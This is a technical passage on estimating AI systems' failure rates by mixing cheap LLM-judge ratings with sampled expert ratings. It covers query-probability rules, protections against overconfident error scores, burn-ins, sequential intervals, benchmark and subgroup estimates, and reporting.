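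Different models often make the same mistakes, so comparing their verdicts is a less independent check than it might seem. Li and colleagues counted how many of 13 judges other than JEV got each of 4,850 items wrong. At least ten were wrong on 311 of the items, and JEV was also wrong on about 90% of those. An evaluator who relied on agreement between models would have classed these items as easy. Many of their labels were questionable, but an evaluator who treats the expert's rating as correct would still count the mismatches with those labels as gaps.

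### Learning from past gaps

An evaluator with earlier expert ratings can use them to train a model that predicts where the cheap rater will be wrong. Zrnic and Candès train one to predict the absolute gap between the cheap and expert ratings from the features of each case, but a model used with the square-root rule should predict the squared gap. The features can include the topic, the type of task, the cheap rater's confidence and whether its verdict changed when the answers were reordered. Zrnic and Candès recommend training the error model on data that wasn't used to train the cheap rater, because a model makes unusually small errors on the examples it was trained on.

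The probe in the calibration table is an error model of this kind. Radharapu and colleagues fitted a linear model to the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, to predict whether the judge's verdict was correct. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the judge, which takes about a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling. However, it requires access to the judge's internals, which commercial services usually don't provide, and the researchers trained it on about 23,000 labeled comparisons.

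The probe was the best calibrated of the three methods on JudgeBench, which it had not seen in training. On RewardBench it was worse calibrated than stated confidence for all six judges, because it underestimated their accuracy on easy tasks. The predictions of a model trained on past errors partly reflect how difficult its training tasks were.

### Starting without expert ratings

An evaluator who is new to a task has no expert ratings for calibrating a score or choosing the scale factor γ. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two solutions. The cheaper one is to reuse the settings from earlier evaluations of other systems, which costs nothing if the ratings from those evaluations already exist. They tested it by estimating how often Gemini 1.5 Flash, the AI model that served as the expensive rater, would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. They fitted Platt scaling and all the policy's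 settings on comparisons between other pairs of models.

Transfer works only if the cheap rater's errors follow the same pattern in both evaluations. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the task changes, for instance from mathematics to summarization. It used eight small judges and eight tasks, which gave 448 transfers. The raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414. This score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

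| Method | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling fitted on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than a calibration carried over from an old one. For four stronger judges, transferred Platt scaling made the probabilities slightly worse on average, while fitting it on the new task still helped. The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a poor predictor of whether a transfer would work. Each test used only 24 items, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

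A few local labels don't always help, though. Li and colleagues fitted temperature scaling separately for each benchmark, using only 64 pairs from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. JEV's probabilities improved on new HaluEval items but got slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.65, which makes a judge more confident, to 4.45, which makes it much less confident.

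The other solution is a burn-in, in which the expert rates every prompt in a first batch. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 prompts to estimate Var(H), the MSE and the policy's settings, and to fit Platt scaling. In the running example, buying both ratings for 200 prompts would cost $4,040, or 40% of the budget.

The evaluator can recover most of that money's value by combining the burn-in ratings with the later estimate. If the active policy worked as well as possible after the burn-in, the combined standard error would be about 1.40 points, compared with 1.24 if the evaluator had known u(x) from the start. With a budget of $40,000, the two standard errors would be closer, at 0.64 and 0.62.

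The burn-in would contain about 20 disagreements, 16 on hard prompts and 4 on easy ones. So few disagreements give only rough estimates, but the square-root rule doesn't need precise ones. If the burn-in happened to find twice or half as many disagreements on easy prompts, the draw would add only about 3% more variance for the same number of expert ratings. The evaluator still needs some way to recognize hard prompts, such as the cheap rater's probability. Twenty disagreements are enough to calibrate such a score but not to train a detailed error model.

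### Learning judges' variances while spending

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies a related problem in which the evaluator learns how noisy the ratings are while spending the budget. The evaluator wants an accurate score for each of K prompts and can buy ratings from several judges with known prices. A judge's scores vary when it rates the same prompt repeatedly, and the variance σ² depends on both the judge and the prompt. The evaluator doesn't know these variances at the start.

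If the evaluator knew the variances, the best plan would be to use, for each prompt, only the judge with the lowest product of price and variance, c · σ². A judge that costs five times as much as another is worth using if its variance is less than a fifth as large. To minimize the total squared error over all prompts, the evaluator should give each prompt a share of the money proportional to √c · σ for its best judge, which is another form of Neyman's rule.

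Their algorithm, Est-IVWE, estimates the variances first:

1. Have every judge rate every prompt the same number of times, N₀.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of each judge's scores on each prompt.
3. Add a margin τ to every standard deviation. The margin shrinks as N₀ grows.
4. Treat the results as the true values and divide the remaining budget according to the best plan.
5. Estimate each prompt's score from the new ratings alone, giving less weight to noisier judges.

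Without the margin, a judge that happened to give a prompt the same score every time in step 1 would appear to have no variance, and that prompt would get almost none of the remaining budget. Using only new ratings in step 5 keeps the estimates unbiased, because the scores used to make the plan aren't reused in the result.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of the total squared error is at most

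(Σ √c · σ) · √(2 ln(4K/δ)/B),

plus a term that shrinks faster as the budget B grows. The sum runs over the prompts, with the price and standard deviation of each prompt's best judge. For large budgets, this is nearly the same limit as for an evaluator who knew the variances in advance. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. The guarantee requires a budget of at least twice the cost of the first phase, which can be a lot of ratings when there are many judges.

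In simulations and in a test with three judges on the HelpSteer2 dataset, the algorithm was more accurate than dividing the ratings equally, and it approached the best plan as the budget grew. On HelpSteer2, however, the error stopped falling before it reached zero. The researchers suggest that the judges' average scores may have differed from the consensus scores used as the truth.

Lee and colleagues' method, described in the earlier sections, differs mainly in assuming that every judge is right on average, so that more ratings always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Their σ² measures how much a judge's ratings of the same item vary, while u(x) measures how much the cheap rater disagrees with the expert. A judge that gives the same wrong rating every time has a variance of zero and a conditional error of 1. Their algorithm therefore can't replace expert ratings unless an evaluator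 has already removed the judges' biases.

An evaluator who needs only the failure rate can leave most prompts without an expert rating and use the money to cover more prompts, while one who needs a score for every response, perhaps to select the best ones, has to spend something on each.

The margin τ is still useful for estimating an average. In the running example, a burn-in of 50 prompts would include about 40 easy ones, and there is a 36% chance the two raters would agree on all of them. An evaluator who concluded from this agreement that u(x) is zero on easy prompts would never send one to the expert.

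## Limiting the damage from wrong error scores

Bad error scores can't bias the corrected mean, because the estimate divides by the query probabilities the evaluator actually used, whatever they were based on. But they can make it very noisy. A prompt with a low score rarely goes to the expert, so if it does and the expert disagrees with the cheap rating, the gap is divided by a small probability and gets a large weight.

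### An overconfident score

Suppose the error scores in the running example are accurate for hard prompts but give a disagreement rate of 0.1% for easy prompts, when the true rate is 2.5%. An evaluator who trusts these scores calculates a scale factor γ of 0.355 and applies the square-root rule, which gives easy prompts a query probability of 1.1% and hard prompts 22.5%. With so few expert ratings, a prompt costs $1.28 on average, so $10,000 covers about 7,820 prompts.

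If the scores were right, the standard error would be 0.80 percentage points. Because they are wrong, it is 1.68 points, which is higher than the 1.52 points from the best uniform rate and not much lower than the 1.79 points from the expert-only study.

Corrections on easy prompts account for about four fifths of the variance. The expert rates about 70 of these prompts and, at a disagreement rate of 2.5%, finds fewer than two errors on average. Each error has a weight of 1/0.0112, or about 89, so correcting it moves the estimate by 1.1 points.

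There is about a 17% chance that the expert finds no errors on easy prompts. The evaluator then calculates a standard error of about 0.75 points, less than half the true figure, and has no sign that anything is wrong. If the errors on easy prompts are evenly split between false alarms and misses, the estimate will still be about right. If they are all false alarms or all misses, it will be off by 2 points on average, and the 95% interval will contain the true value only about a quarter of the time. Over all repetitions, including those in which the expert finds errors, the interval would contain the true value about 86% of the time.

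### Which mistakes do the most harm

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in Proposition 8. Each prompt has a weight of 1/π(x) under a policy π. If the weights under the evaluator's policy exceed those under the best policy by at most δ on average over all prompts, and the squared gap between the two ratings is never more than b, then the variance of a contribution is at most b · δ higher than under the best policy.

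For ratings of 0 or 1, b is 1. The average excess weight in the example is about 59, so by the proposition the variance can rise by at most about 59. It actually rises from 0.68 to 2.20. The limit is so loose because it covers the case where the raters disagree on every prompt, and they disagree on only 2.5% of the easy ones.

The proposition is more useful as a guide to which mistakes to avoid. Only weights that are too large can raise the variance of a contribution, so the mistake to avoid is setting a score too low. A corollary for small mistakes shows that the possible damage is proportional to 1/ε^(3/2), where ε is the lowest conditional error of any prompt. If ε is a quarter as large, the same mistake can do eight times as much damage. Evaluators should therefore be most suspicious of their lowest error scores.

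When scores are too high, the evaluator buys too many expert ratings per prompt and can afford fewer prompts. Proposition 8 doesn't account for the resulting loss of precision, which is usually much smaller than the loss from scores that are too low. If the scores in the example overstated the error on easy prompts by the same 2.4 points, putting it at 4.9%, the standard error would be 1.26 points, compared with 1.24 for accurate scores.

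### Setting a floor

The simplest protection is a minimum query probability. The evaluator calculates the probabilities as usual, then raises any below the minimum to that level before making the draw. With a minimum of 5%, no gap in the example can count more than 20 times. The budget covers about 5,270 prompts instead of 7,820, but the expert rates about 211 easy ones instead of 70. The standard error falls from 1.68 to 1.24 points, which is as good as it would be with accurate scores.

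The floor also helps the evaluator discover that the scores are wrong. If the scores were right, the expert would probably find no errors among the 211 easy prompts. She will instead find about five, and the evaluator can use those errors to correct the scores for later prompts.

To choose a floor, the evaluator can estimate how high the error on the safest-looking prompts could plausibly be. With γ at 0.355, a floor of 5% is the probability that the square-root rule would give to a prompt with a conditional error of (0.05/0.355)², or 2%. If the expert has checked n randomly chosen low-score prompts and found no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for such prompts is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 150 prompts therefore supports a floor of 5%, but finding none in 40 gives an upper limit of 7.5%, which calls for a floor of nearly 10%.

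A fixed floor on query probabilities can be badly wrong when prices change. If a cheap rating cost $0.002 instead of $0.20, the best query probabilities in the example would be 0.6% for easy prompts and 2.6% for hard ones. With a 5% floor, both kinds would go to the expert equally often, and the active policy would lose its whole benefit. Setting a minimum for the error score, such as 2%, avoids this because the query probabilities still adjust to the prices.

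The evaluator must apply the floor to the probabilities before the draw. Capping the weights afterwards, when a single prompt turns out to dominate the result, can bias the estimate. If easy prompts had a 1.1% chance of reaching the expert and the evaluator counts their gaps 20 times instead of 89, less than a quarter of the necessary correction remains. If the errors on easy prompts all run in the same direction, this biases the estimate by about 1.6 points.

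### Mixing with a uniform rate

Another option is to mix each query probability with the overall average, which leaves the expected number of expert ratings unchanged. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes an equal mix as the default in Zrnic and Candès's implementation of active inference. In the example, the average query probability is 5.4%, so an equal mix raises the probability for easy prompts from 1.1% to 3.3% and lowers it for hard ones from 22.5% to 13.9%.

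An equal mix of the original and uniform policies gives every prompt at least half the probability it would have under either one. The term E[u/π], through which the policy affects the variance, is therefore at most twice as large as under the better of the two policies, however wrong the scores are. In the example, the mix is better than both.

The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, under each kind of protection. In both columns, the error score for easy prompts is 0.1%.

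| Protection | Scores are right (easy-prompt error 0.1%) | Scores are wrong (easy-prompt error 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| 2% floor | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| 5% floor | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| 10% floor | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Equal mix with uniform | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| Best uniform rate instead | 1.40 | 1.52 |

Mixing always moves the policy toward uniform, even when the scores are good. If the scores gave the correct 2.5% for easy prompts, an equal mix would raise the standard error from 1.24 to 1.30 points. A 5% floor would change nothing, because the square-root rule already gives those prompts 6.5%. The right proportion depends on how good the scores are, and the evaluator can't learn that without expert ratings.

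### Robust sampling

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses expert ratings to choose how far to move toward the uniform policy. It defines a budget-preserving path, a series of policies that starts at the active policy and ends at the uniform one, all with the same average query probability. A number ρ between 0 and 1 marks the position along the path. The mix above is the halfway point of the linear path.

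Their recommended default is the geometric path, on which

π_ρ(x) is proportional to π(x)^(1−ρ) · p^ρ,

where p is the uniform rate. Since p is the same for every prompt, this amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1 − ρ and rescaling the results so that their average stays at p.

The geometric path also fixes policies that make the query probability proportional to u(x), which are no better than a uniform rate even when u(x) is known. If the path starts from such a policy, the query probability at position ρ is proportional to u(x)^(1−ρ). The midpoint, ρ = 1/2, gives the square-root rule, so it is the best point on the path if the scores are accurate.

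#### Choosing the point on the path

To find the best ρ, the evaluator first uses a burn-in or earlier expert ratings to compute û(x), an estimate of the conditional error. The evaluator then tries a grid of values for ρ and keeps the one with the smallest average of û(x)/π_ρ(x). If the chosen ρ approaches the best value as the data grow, the final evaluation estimate will, in large samples, be at least as precise as at either end of the path.

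This search can't detect a mistake in û itself. If the starting policy already follows the square-root rule based on û, then ρ = 0 always looks best, so the evaluator in the example would keep the overconfident policy.

Li and colleagues therefore add a minimax step, which picks the policy with the best worst case. They suppose that the true error on prompt i is û(x_i) + ε_i, where the εs can take any values whose squares sum to at most c². For each ρ, the evaluator calculates the highest variance that any such set of εs could produce, and then chooses the ρ for which this is lowest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the quantity to minimize is

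(1/n) · [ Σ û(x_i)/π_ρ(x_i) + c · √(Σ 1/π_ρ(x_i)²) ].

The second sum penalizes large weights. With c = 0 the evaluator trusts the scores completely, and as c grows the best policy moves toward uniform.

In the overconfident example, setting c to the true size of the mistake makes hard prompts about four times as likely to reach the expert as easy ones, instead of 20 times. The standard error is then 1.26 points. Setting c to half or twice the true size raises it only to 1.28, so the evaluator needs only a rough idea of how wrong the scores could be.

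Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation, fitting the error estimate on part of the labeled data and checking it on the rest. They warn that a poor choice of c can leave the policy too close to uniform or too far from it. Cross-validation also needs a burn-in that contains some of the unexpected errors, so a floor is still worthwhile when the burn-in is short.

The method also takes the average query probability as given, so the evaluator still has to use prices to set it. In the example, the overconfident scores lead the evaluator to set it at 5.4% instead of the best value of 10.3%, but the robust policy still has nearly the same standard error as the best policy.

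#### Tests on surveys and text

The researchers measured performance by effective sample size, which they define as the number of labels that uniform sampling would need to reach the same precision with the same predictions. They ran 500 trials for each setting and aimed for 90% intervals.

The first test used a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers estimated the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a small neural network to predict each person's answer from other survey data. When they trained the network on little data, active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling and varied much more from trial to trial. Robust sampling did better than both.

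In one version of this test, the researchers moved along the geometric path without the minimax step, and results still improved noticeably. Their starting policy made the query probability proportional to the smaller of the two predicted probabilities. For a yes-or-no answer, this is close to u(x) if the network is well calibrated. Part of the gain may therefore have come from moving toward the square-root rule, which would help even if the error scores were perfect.

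Another version estimated the errors from a burn-in, whose cost counted toward the budget. After a short burn-in, active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling, and it became the better of the two only as the burn-in grew. Robust sampling was never worse than either. The chosen ρ fell as the burn-in grew, so the method relied more on the error estimates as they improved. A test that estimated the relationship between age and income in Californian census data gave similar results.

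Three further tests are closer to AI evaluation because the cheap ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o, which labeled texts and stated its confidence in each label. The tests estimated the share of news articles with a right-leaning bias, the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Active sampling, with query probabilities proportional to one minus the stated confidence, often gave wide intervals because GPT-4o was overconfident. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than active or uniform sampling, and on some tasks it was much better than both.

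In a small simulation, the error estimates were half the true size in one region and a quarter too high elsewhere. With 1,400 labels, active sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213 and robust sampling had 1,491, a gain of 6.5% over uniform sampling. If the cases were spread evenly over the range, even the ideal sampling probability for each region would have gained only about 7%. Using a separate limit on the score errors in the region with underestimated errors raised the effective sample size only to 1,495.

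### Learning the curve from score to probability

OPAL, the method of Ma and Candès, doesn't start from a fixed rule such as the square root. It learns a smooth curve that turns an error score into a query probability, in these steps:

1. Calculate an error score for every case, such as g(1 − g) for a predicted probability g.
2. Estimate how much each case's error contributes to the variance of the final result.
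3. Write the query probability as e^(−s), where s is a smooth function of the score. Ma and Candès build s from a spline, which consists of short polynomial pieces joined together.
4. Choose the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance, while keeping every probability at or below 1 and the expected number of labels within the budget.
5. Make the random draws, collect the labels and calculate the corrected estimate, with power tuning if desired.

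Step 4 is a convex program, meaning that any local optimum is also the best solution overall, so standard software can solve it reliably. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a mixing proportion. A spline with only a few pieces can't give one case a tiny probability without changing the probabilities of others with similar scores, and it can't easily follow the square-root rule down to zero as the score approaches zero.

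This smoothing protects against random noise in individual scores, but not necessarily against scores that are too low for a whole class of prompts. The running example has only two different scores, and a smooth curve can pass through any two points. So if the evaluator used the overconfident scores in step 2, OPAL would choose the same probabilities as the square-root rule for the same expected number of expert ratings. To correct the estimates in step 2, the evaluator needs expert ratings of low-score prompts.

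OPAL can also be used to estimate quantities other than an average. The main test used 19,596 patients from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under 40 and older patients. The odds are the number of patients with the condition divided by the number without it, and the younger group's odds were 0.265 times the older group's. Only about a fifth of the patients were under 40, so labels from that group were especially useful. An evaluator comparing a chatbot's failures in a common language and a rare one faces a similar problem.

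With labels for 10% to 20% of the patients, OPAL reached an effective sample size of nearly three times the number of labels. It did better than both uniform sampling and an equal mix of active and uniform sampling, and its results varied less between trials. Its effective sample size can't be compared with those for robust sampling, because Ma and Candès measure effective sample size against randomly sampled labels used without predictions. The classifier had been trained on CheXpert data, so its predictions may have been more accurate than they would be for new patients.

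OPAL's advantage may also come partly from how it divides labels between the groups. It calculates the best division, while the active policy in these tests divided labels in proportion to group size. The researchers note that a different division might have improved the active policy's results.

Two harder tests used weaker predictions. In the first, a classifier identified an aggressive type of breast cancer from tissue images of 932 patients. It was right about 80% of the time, although always answering "no" would have been right for 83% of the full dataset. Active sampling gained almost nothing over using the labels alone, but OPAL did better, particularly with larger budgets. In the second, a language model judged whether headlines expressed the view that global warming is a serious concern, and the researchers used 200 labeled headlines to learn how its stated confidence related to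 its errors. OPAL with a policy fixed in advance did better than active sampling with a policy updated along the way.

In a simulation with unequal groups and about 2,000 labels, OPAL's effective sample size fell from 3,500 with the true uncertainties to 2,750 with estimates from a model trained on 200 cases. With those estimates, active and uniform sampling both gave wider intervals than using the labels alone. In a separate test on protein structures, intervals from both OPAL and active sampling sometimes contained the true value less often than they should when there were fewer than about 500 labels.

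### When failures are rare

Low-score prompts matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose 0.5% of a system's responses are harmful, and a monitor (an AI model that screens responses for harm) flags 2% of all responses, including four fifths of the harmful ones. One in five flagged responses is harmful, compared with about one in a thousand of the rest.

Under the square-root rule, the expert rates nearly four unflagged responses for every flagged one. This is because there are 49 times as many unflagged responses, while the square root of the conditional error is only about 12.5 times smaller for them.

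The table shows the best policy for a budget of $10,000 at the running example's prices. The cheap rating is the probability of harm, which is 20% for flagged responses and 0.1% for the rest. The formula would give flagged responses a query probability above 1, so the expert rates all of them.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 2% | 98% |
| Share of all harm | 80% | 20% |
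| Query probability | 100% | 8.8% |
| Expert ratings | 86 | 371 |
| Harmful responses the expert would find, on average | 17 | 0.4 |

About 80% of the expert ratings go to unflagged responses, even though the expert will probably find none of them harmful. The standard error is 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.30 at the best uniform rate and 0.32 for the expert-only study.

The usual confidence interval is unreliable here because the result depends heavily on whether the expert finds a single harmful response that the monitor missed. She has about a 68% chance of finding none, in which case the estimate is about 0.40%. If she finds one, the estimate rises to about 0.66%.

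An overconfident evaluator would do worse. If the evaluator believed that only one in 100,000 unflagged responses was harmful, the expert would see about 110 unflagged responses and, in roughly nine studies out of ten, find no harm among them. The evaluator would then typically report a harm rate of 0.4%, give or take 0.1 points, which is little more than the rate of harm that the monitor catches.

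The evaluator can avoid this by reporting a separate upper limit for the unflagged responses. If the expert rates 371 of them and finds no harm, the 95% upper limit on their rate of harm is about 3/371, or 0.8%, which is eight times the true rate. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 expert ratings with no harmful responses and cost $60,000.

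## Running the evaluation and reporting the result

An evaluator who has error scores and has protected the policy against bad ones can run the study in nine steps:

1. Write down which average the study will estimate and for which population of prompts.
2. Price both raters, counting the cost of running the system as part of the cheap rating.
3. Buy a cheap rating and compute an error score for every prompt.
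4. Turn each score into a query probability π(x), apply any floor, and save the result.
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each prompt, and send the prompt to the expert if the number is below π(x).
6. Collect the expert ratings without showing the expert the cheap ones.
7. Stop at a point chosen in advance.
8. Compute the corrected mean and its interval from the saved probabilities.
9. Check the draw and the result.

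The evaluator has to save π(x) before the draw because the estimate divides by it. If someone recomputes the probabilities later with a newer version of the judge, the new values won't match the ones used to choose which prompts the expert saw. Saving the seed of the random number generator lets an outsider repeat the draw.

An expert who sees the cheap rating may be swayed by it, which shrinks the correction. The cheap rater in the first section is right 90% of the time and averages 26% when the true rate is 20%. If experts who see its ratings go along with half of its mistakes, the corrected mean will approach 23%. The expert also shouldn't see the error score, since a high score suggests that something is wrong. If an expert can't rate a prompt, another expert should do it, because dropping the prompt changes its query probability.

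The number of expert ratings varies from draw to draw, so the evaluator needs a small budget reserve. In the running example, the best active policy uses 456 expert ratings on average, and the number typically varies by about 20, or $400.

### Updating the policy during the study

The evaluator can make all the draws at once or work through the prompts in random order and improve the scores as expert ratings come in. A single batch is simpler and works well if good scores already exist, while updating helps most when they don't. Zrnic and Candès tested updating on the Biden survey from the previous section, starting with a predictor trained on only ten answers. Retraining it after every 100 new answers reduced the number of answers needed by around 40% compared with leaving it unchanged.

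Updating makes the contributions depend on one another, so the usual proof that the interval is valid no longer applies. Zrnic and Candès instead use a central limit theorem for martingales, which are sequences whose next change has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far. The corrected mean has this structure if the cheap rater and the policy for each prompt use only information from earlier prompts. Given that information, the expected value of the contribution Δ is still the true failure rate, so the running sum of the differences between the contributions and the true rate is a martingale.

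The theorem also requires the average variance of the contributions to approach a fixed value as the study goes on, which it will if the updates become smaller. In addition, no single contribution may dominate the total variance, which is another reason to avoid very small query probabilities. When the theorem's conditions hold, the interval formula stays the same.

Zrnic and Candès also describe how to avoid spending the money too early. At each prompt, they compare the number of expert ratings bought so far with the number an even pace would have allowed, and cap the query probability at the difference. The cap falls to zero when the study is ahead of schedule, which on its own would break the correction, so they mix the capped policy with the uniform rate. If the scores stay low and money is left over, they occasionally ignore the scores and use the whole remaining allowance.

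### Looking at the result early

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator calculates it once, at a planned point. If the evaluator calculates it at five evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%, and at ten points it is about 19%.

An evaluator who can stop at a favorable result is more likely to pass a system that should fail. Suppose the hospital from the first section sets its limit at 25%, and the system's true rate is exactly 25%. With one planned check, the system passes 2.5% of the time. If the developer checks ten times and stops at the first interval below the limit, the system passes nearly 10% of the time, and with unlimited checks it would eventually pass.

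Time-uniform intervals remove this problem. They contain the true value at every point of the study simultaneously, with a probability of at least 95%, so the evaluator may stop at any time for any reason. Zrnic and Candès show that the corrected mean can use a version by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which is based on betting. For each possible failure rate m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. After each prompt, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

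1 + b · (Δ − m),

where b is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier prompts and small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If m is the true rate, this factor averages 1 and the game is fair. In a fair game the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. The interval therefore leaves out every m against which the gambler's wealth has reached $20.

The protection makes the intervals wider because the bets have to allow for the largest possible contribution. With a lowest query probability of 6.5%, a contribution can range from about −14.5 to 15.5. When Zrnic and Candès applied a betting method to the survey, active sampling still gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling, but all the intervals contained the true value more often than required.

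An evaluator who wants to check the results only a few times during the evaluation can schedule the checks in advance, as researchers do in clinical trials. With five evenly spaced checks, extending each interval 2.41 standard errors either side of the estimate, rather than 1.96, keeps the chance that any of the intervals misses the true value at about 5%.

### Pooling the burn-in with the later estimate

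The plain average of the burn-in's expert ratings is itself an estimate of the failure rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine it with the later corrected mean, weighting each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its variance. They estimate both variances from the burn-in and state that the combined estimate is still unbiased.

That is true if the weights are fixed in advance, but generally not if they are estimated from the burn-in. If a share p̂ of n burn-in prompts are failures, the estimated variance of their average is p̂(1 − p̂)/n. For failure rates below 50%, a burn-in that happens to find few failures has a smaller estimated variance than one that finds many, so it gets more weight, which pulls the pooled estimate down.

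In the running example, with a burn-in of 200 prompts, the ideal weight on the burn-in is 24%. If the failure rate in the burn-in is 17%, the weight rises to 27%, and if it is 23%, the weight falls to 23%. Because lower failure rates get more weight, the pooled estimate has a bias of about −0.06 points, treating the later estimate's variance as known. This is negligible compared with the pooled estimate's standard error of 1.40 points.

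This bias is more serious when failures are rare. If the system fails on 1% of prompts, about 13% of burn-ins of this size will contain no failures. A burn-in with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so the formula gives it all the weight and the pooled estimate is 0%, regardless of the later ratings. If the burn-in and the later estimate are equally precise, the pooled estimate averages about 0.87% instead of 1%.

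The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the weight before the burn-in. In the running example, a weight of 25% gives the same standard error of 1.40 points with no bias. The choice doesn't have to be exact, since any weight between 15% and 35% keeps the standard error below 1.45 points.

The tutorial for the GLIDE software package pools differently. It treats burn-in prompts as ordinary prompts with a query probability of 1, so the burn-in is weighted by its number of prompts. This weight hardly depends on the ratings, but it makes poor use of them. In the running example, the burn-in would get a weight of only 7%, and the standard error would be 1.51 points, compared with 1.61 if the burn-in were left out entirely.

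### A fixed benchmark

The formulas for the best query probabilities assume that the evaluator can always get more prompts, but many evaluations use a fixed benchmark. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave limited datasets to future work. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 prompts with the running example's mix of easy and hard ones. Cheap ratings for all of them cost $400, and the remaining $9,600 buys 480 expert ratings, enough for 24% of the prompts. The square-root rule still applies, so a hard prompt should be four times as likely as an easy one to go to the expert, which means sending 15% of easy prompts and 60% of hard ones.

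The variance that the draw adds to each contribution is

0.8 × 0.025 × (1/0.15 − 1) + 0.2 × 0.40 × (1/0.60 − 1) = 0.167.

Adding Var(H) = 0.16, dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.28 points. This figure is right if the 2,000 prompts are a random sample of user prompts and the evaluator wants the failure rate on all user prompts.

If the evaluator wants only the average over these 2,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.167/2,000), or 0.91 points. Var(H) drops out because it measures how much the average would change with a different set of prompts, and here the set is fixed. If an expert rated all 2,000 prompts, there would be no uncertainty about the benchmark's average, but the estimate for the wider population of prompts would still have a standard error of 0.89 points.

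The ordinary interval is therefore too wide for the benchmark's average. In this example, a nominal 95% interval would contain that average more than 99% of the time. Ma and Candès give an estimate of the smaller variance that needs only the prompts with an expert rating:

(1/N²) · Σ (1 − π(x))/π(x)² · (H − G)²,

where N is the number of prompts in the benchmark. Each disagreement on an easy prompt adds 37.8 to the sum, and each one on a hard prompt adds 1.1. The expert would find about six disagreements on easy prompts and 96 on hard ones, and those six account for about two thirds of the total.

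A hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the wider interval, while the narrower one suits a developer who wants to know how the system scored on a standard test. Expert ratings alone would make both intervals wider. With experts rating a random 500 of the 2,000 prompts, the uncertainty would be 1.79 points for the wider population and 1.55 for the benchmark.

### Comparing two systems

To estimate the difference between two systems, the evaluator can treat a question and both systems' responses as one prompt, which Angelopoulos and colleagues allow. The expert rating becomes H_A − H_B, the cheap rating becomes G_A − G_B, and the corrected mean is calculated as before. Each expert rating now costs twice as much because it covers two responses.

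The conditional error in the square-root rule also changes. It is now the expected value of (d_A − d_B)², where d_A and d_B are the gaps between the expert and cheap ratings on the two responses, rather than the expected squared gap for either system. If the cheap rater raises a false alarm on both responses, the two gaps cancel and the expert isn't needed. A policy tuned for one system's failure rate would often send such prompts to the expert.

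A joint draw has the expert rate both responses or neither. If the evaluator instead draws separately for each response, with the same query probabilities, d_A² + d_B² replaces (d_A − d_B)² in the variance. Joint draws give a lower variance when the cheap rater tends to make the same mistakes on both systems, but a higher one when it favors one of them. For example, if it wrongly flags A's response and misses a failure in B's, (d_A − d_B)² is 4, while d_A² + d_B² is 2.

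Using the same questions for both systems helps in either case. If both systems fail on 20% of questions and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the variance between questions is 0.16, half of what it would be if each system answered different questions.

### Rates for subgroups

A policy that is best for estimating the overall average can give a very imprecise estimate for a small group. Suppose 100 of the benchmark's 2,000 prompts are in a rare language, with the same shares of easy and hard prompts as the rest. The expert would rate only about 24 of them, and the standard error of the group's average would be 4.1 points, compared with 0.91 for the overall average.

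Sending all 100 rare-language prompts to the expert removes the uncertainty about that group's average on the benchmark. This leaves 76 fewer expert ratings for the other 1,900 prompts, but the overall standard error rises only from 0.91 to 1.02 points. An evaluator who plans to report subgroup results should therefore choose the groups before setting the probabilities. If the cheap rater is also less accurate in the rare language, error scores learned from the common language will be too low for the rare one.

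For estimating the difference between two groups' failure rates, the best query probability is proportional to √u(x) divided by the group's share of all prompts. This follows from Ma and Candès's approach of calculating how much each case contributes to the variance of the quantity of interest. If the cheap rater is equally accurate in both groups and no probability reaches 1, both groups get the same number of expert ratings, even if one group is much smaller.

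For a ratio of odds, the probability is also divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the group's failure rate. With equal error scores and group sizes, a group with a 5% failure rate would get expert ratings 3.4 times as often as one with a 20% rate, because a small absolute change in a low rate changes its odds by a large proportion.

### What a report should contain

A reader needs more than a point estimate and an interval to judge the study. The table lists what else the report should include, with typical values for the 2,000-prompt benchmark when no burn-in was needed.

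| Item | In the example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Query probabilities | 15% and 60% | Whether every prompt could reach the expert |
| Largest weight | 6.7 | How far one disagreement can move the estimate (0.33 points here) |
| Expert ratings per score band | 240 easy, 240 hard | Whether the draw followed the plan |
| Disagreements per score band | 6 easy, 96 hard | Whether the error scores were right |
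| Coverage in repeated trials | Close to 95% | Whether the interval can be trusted |
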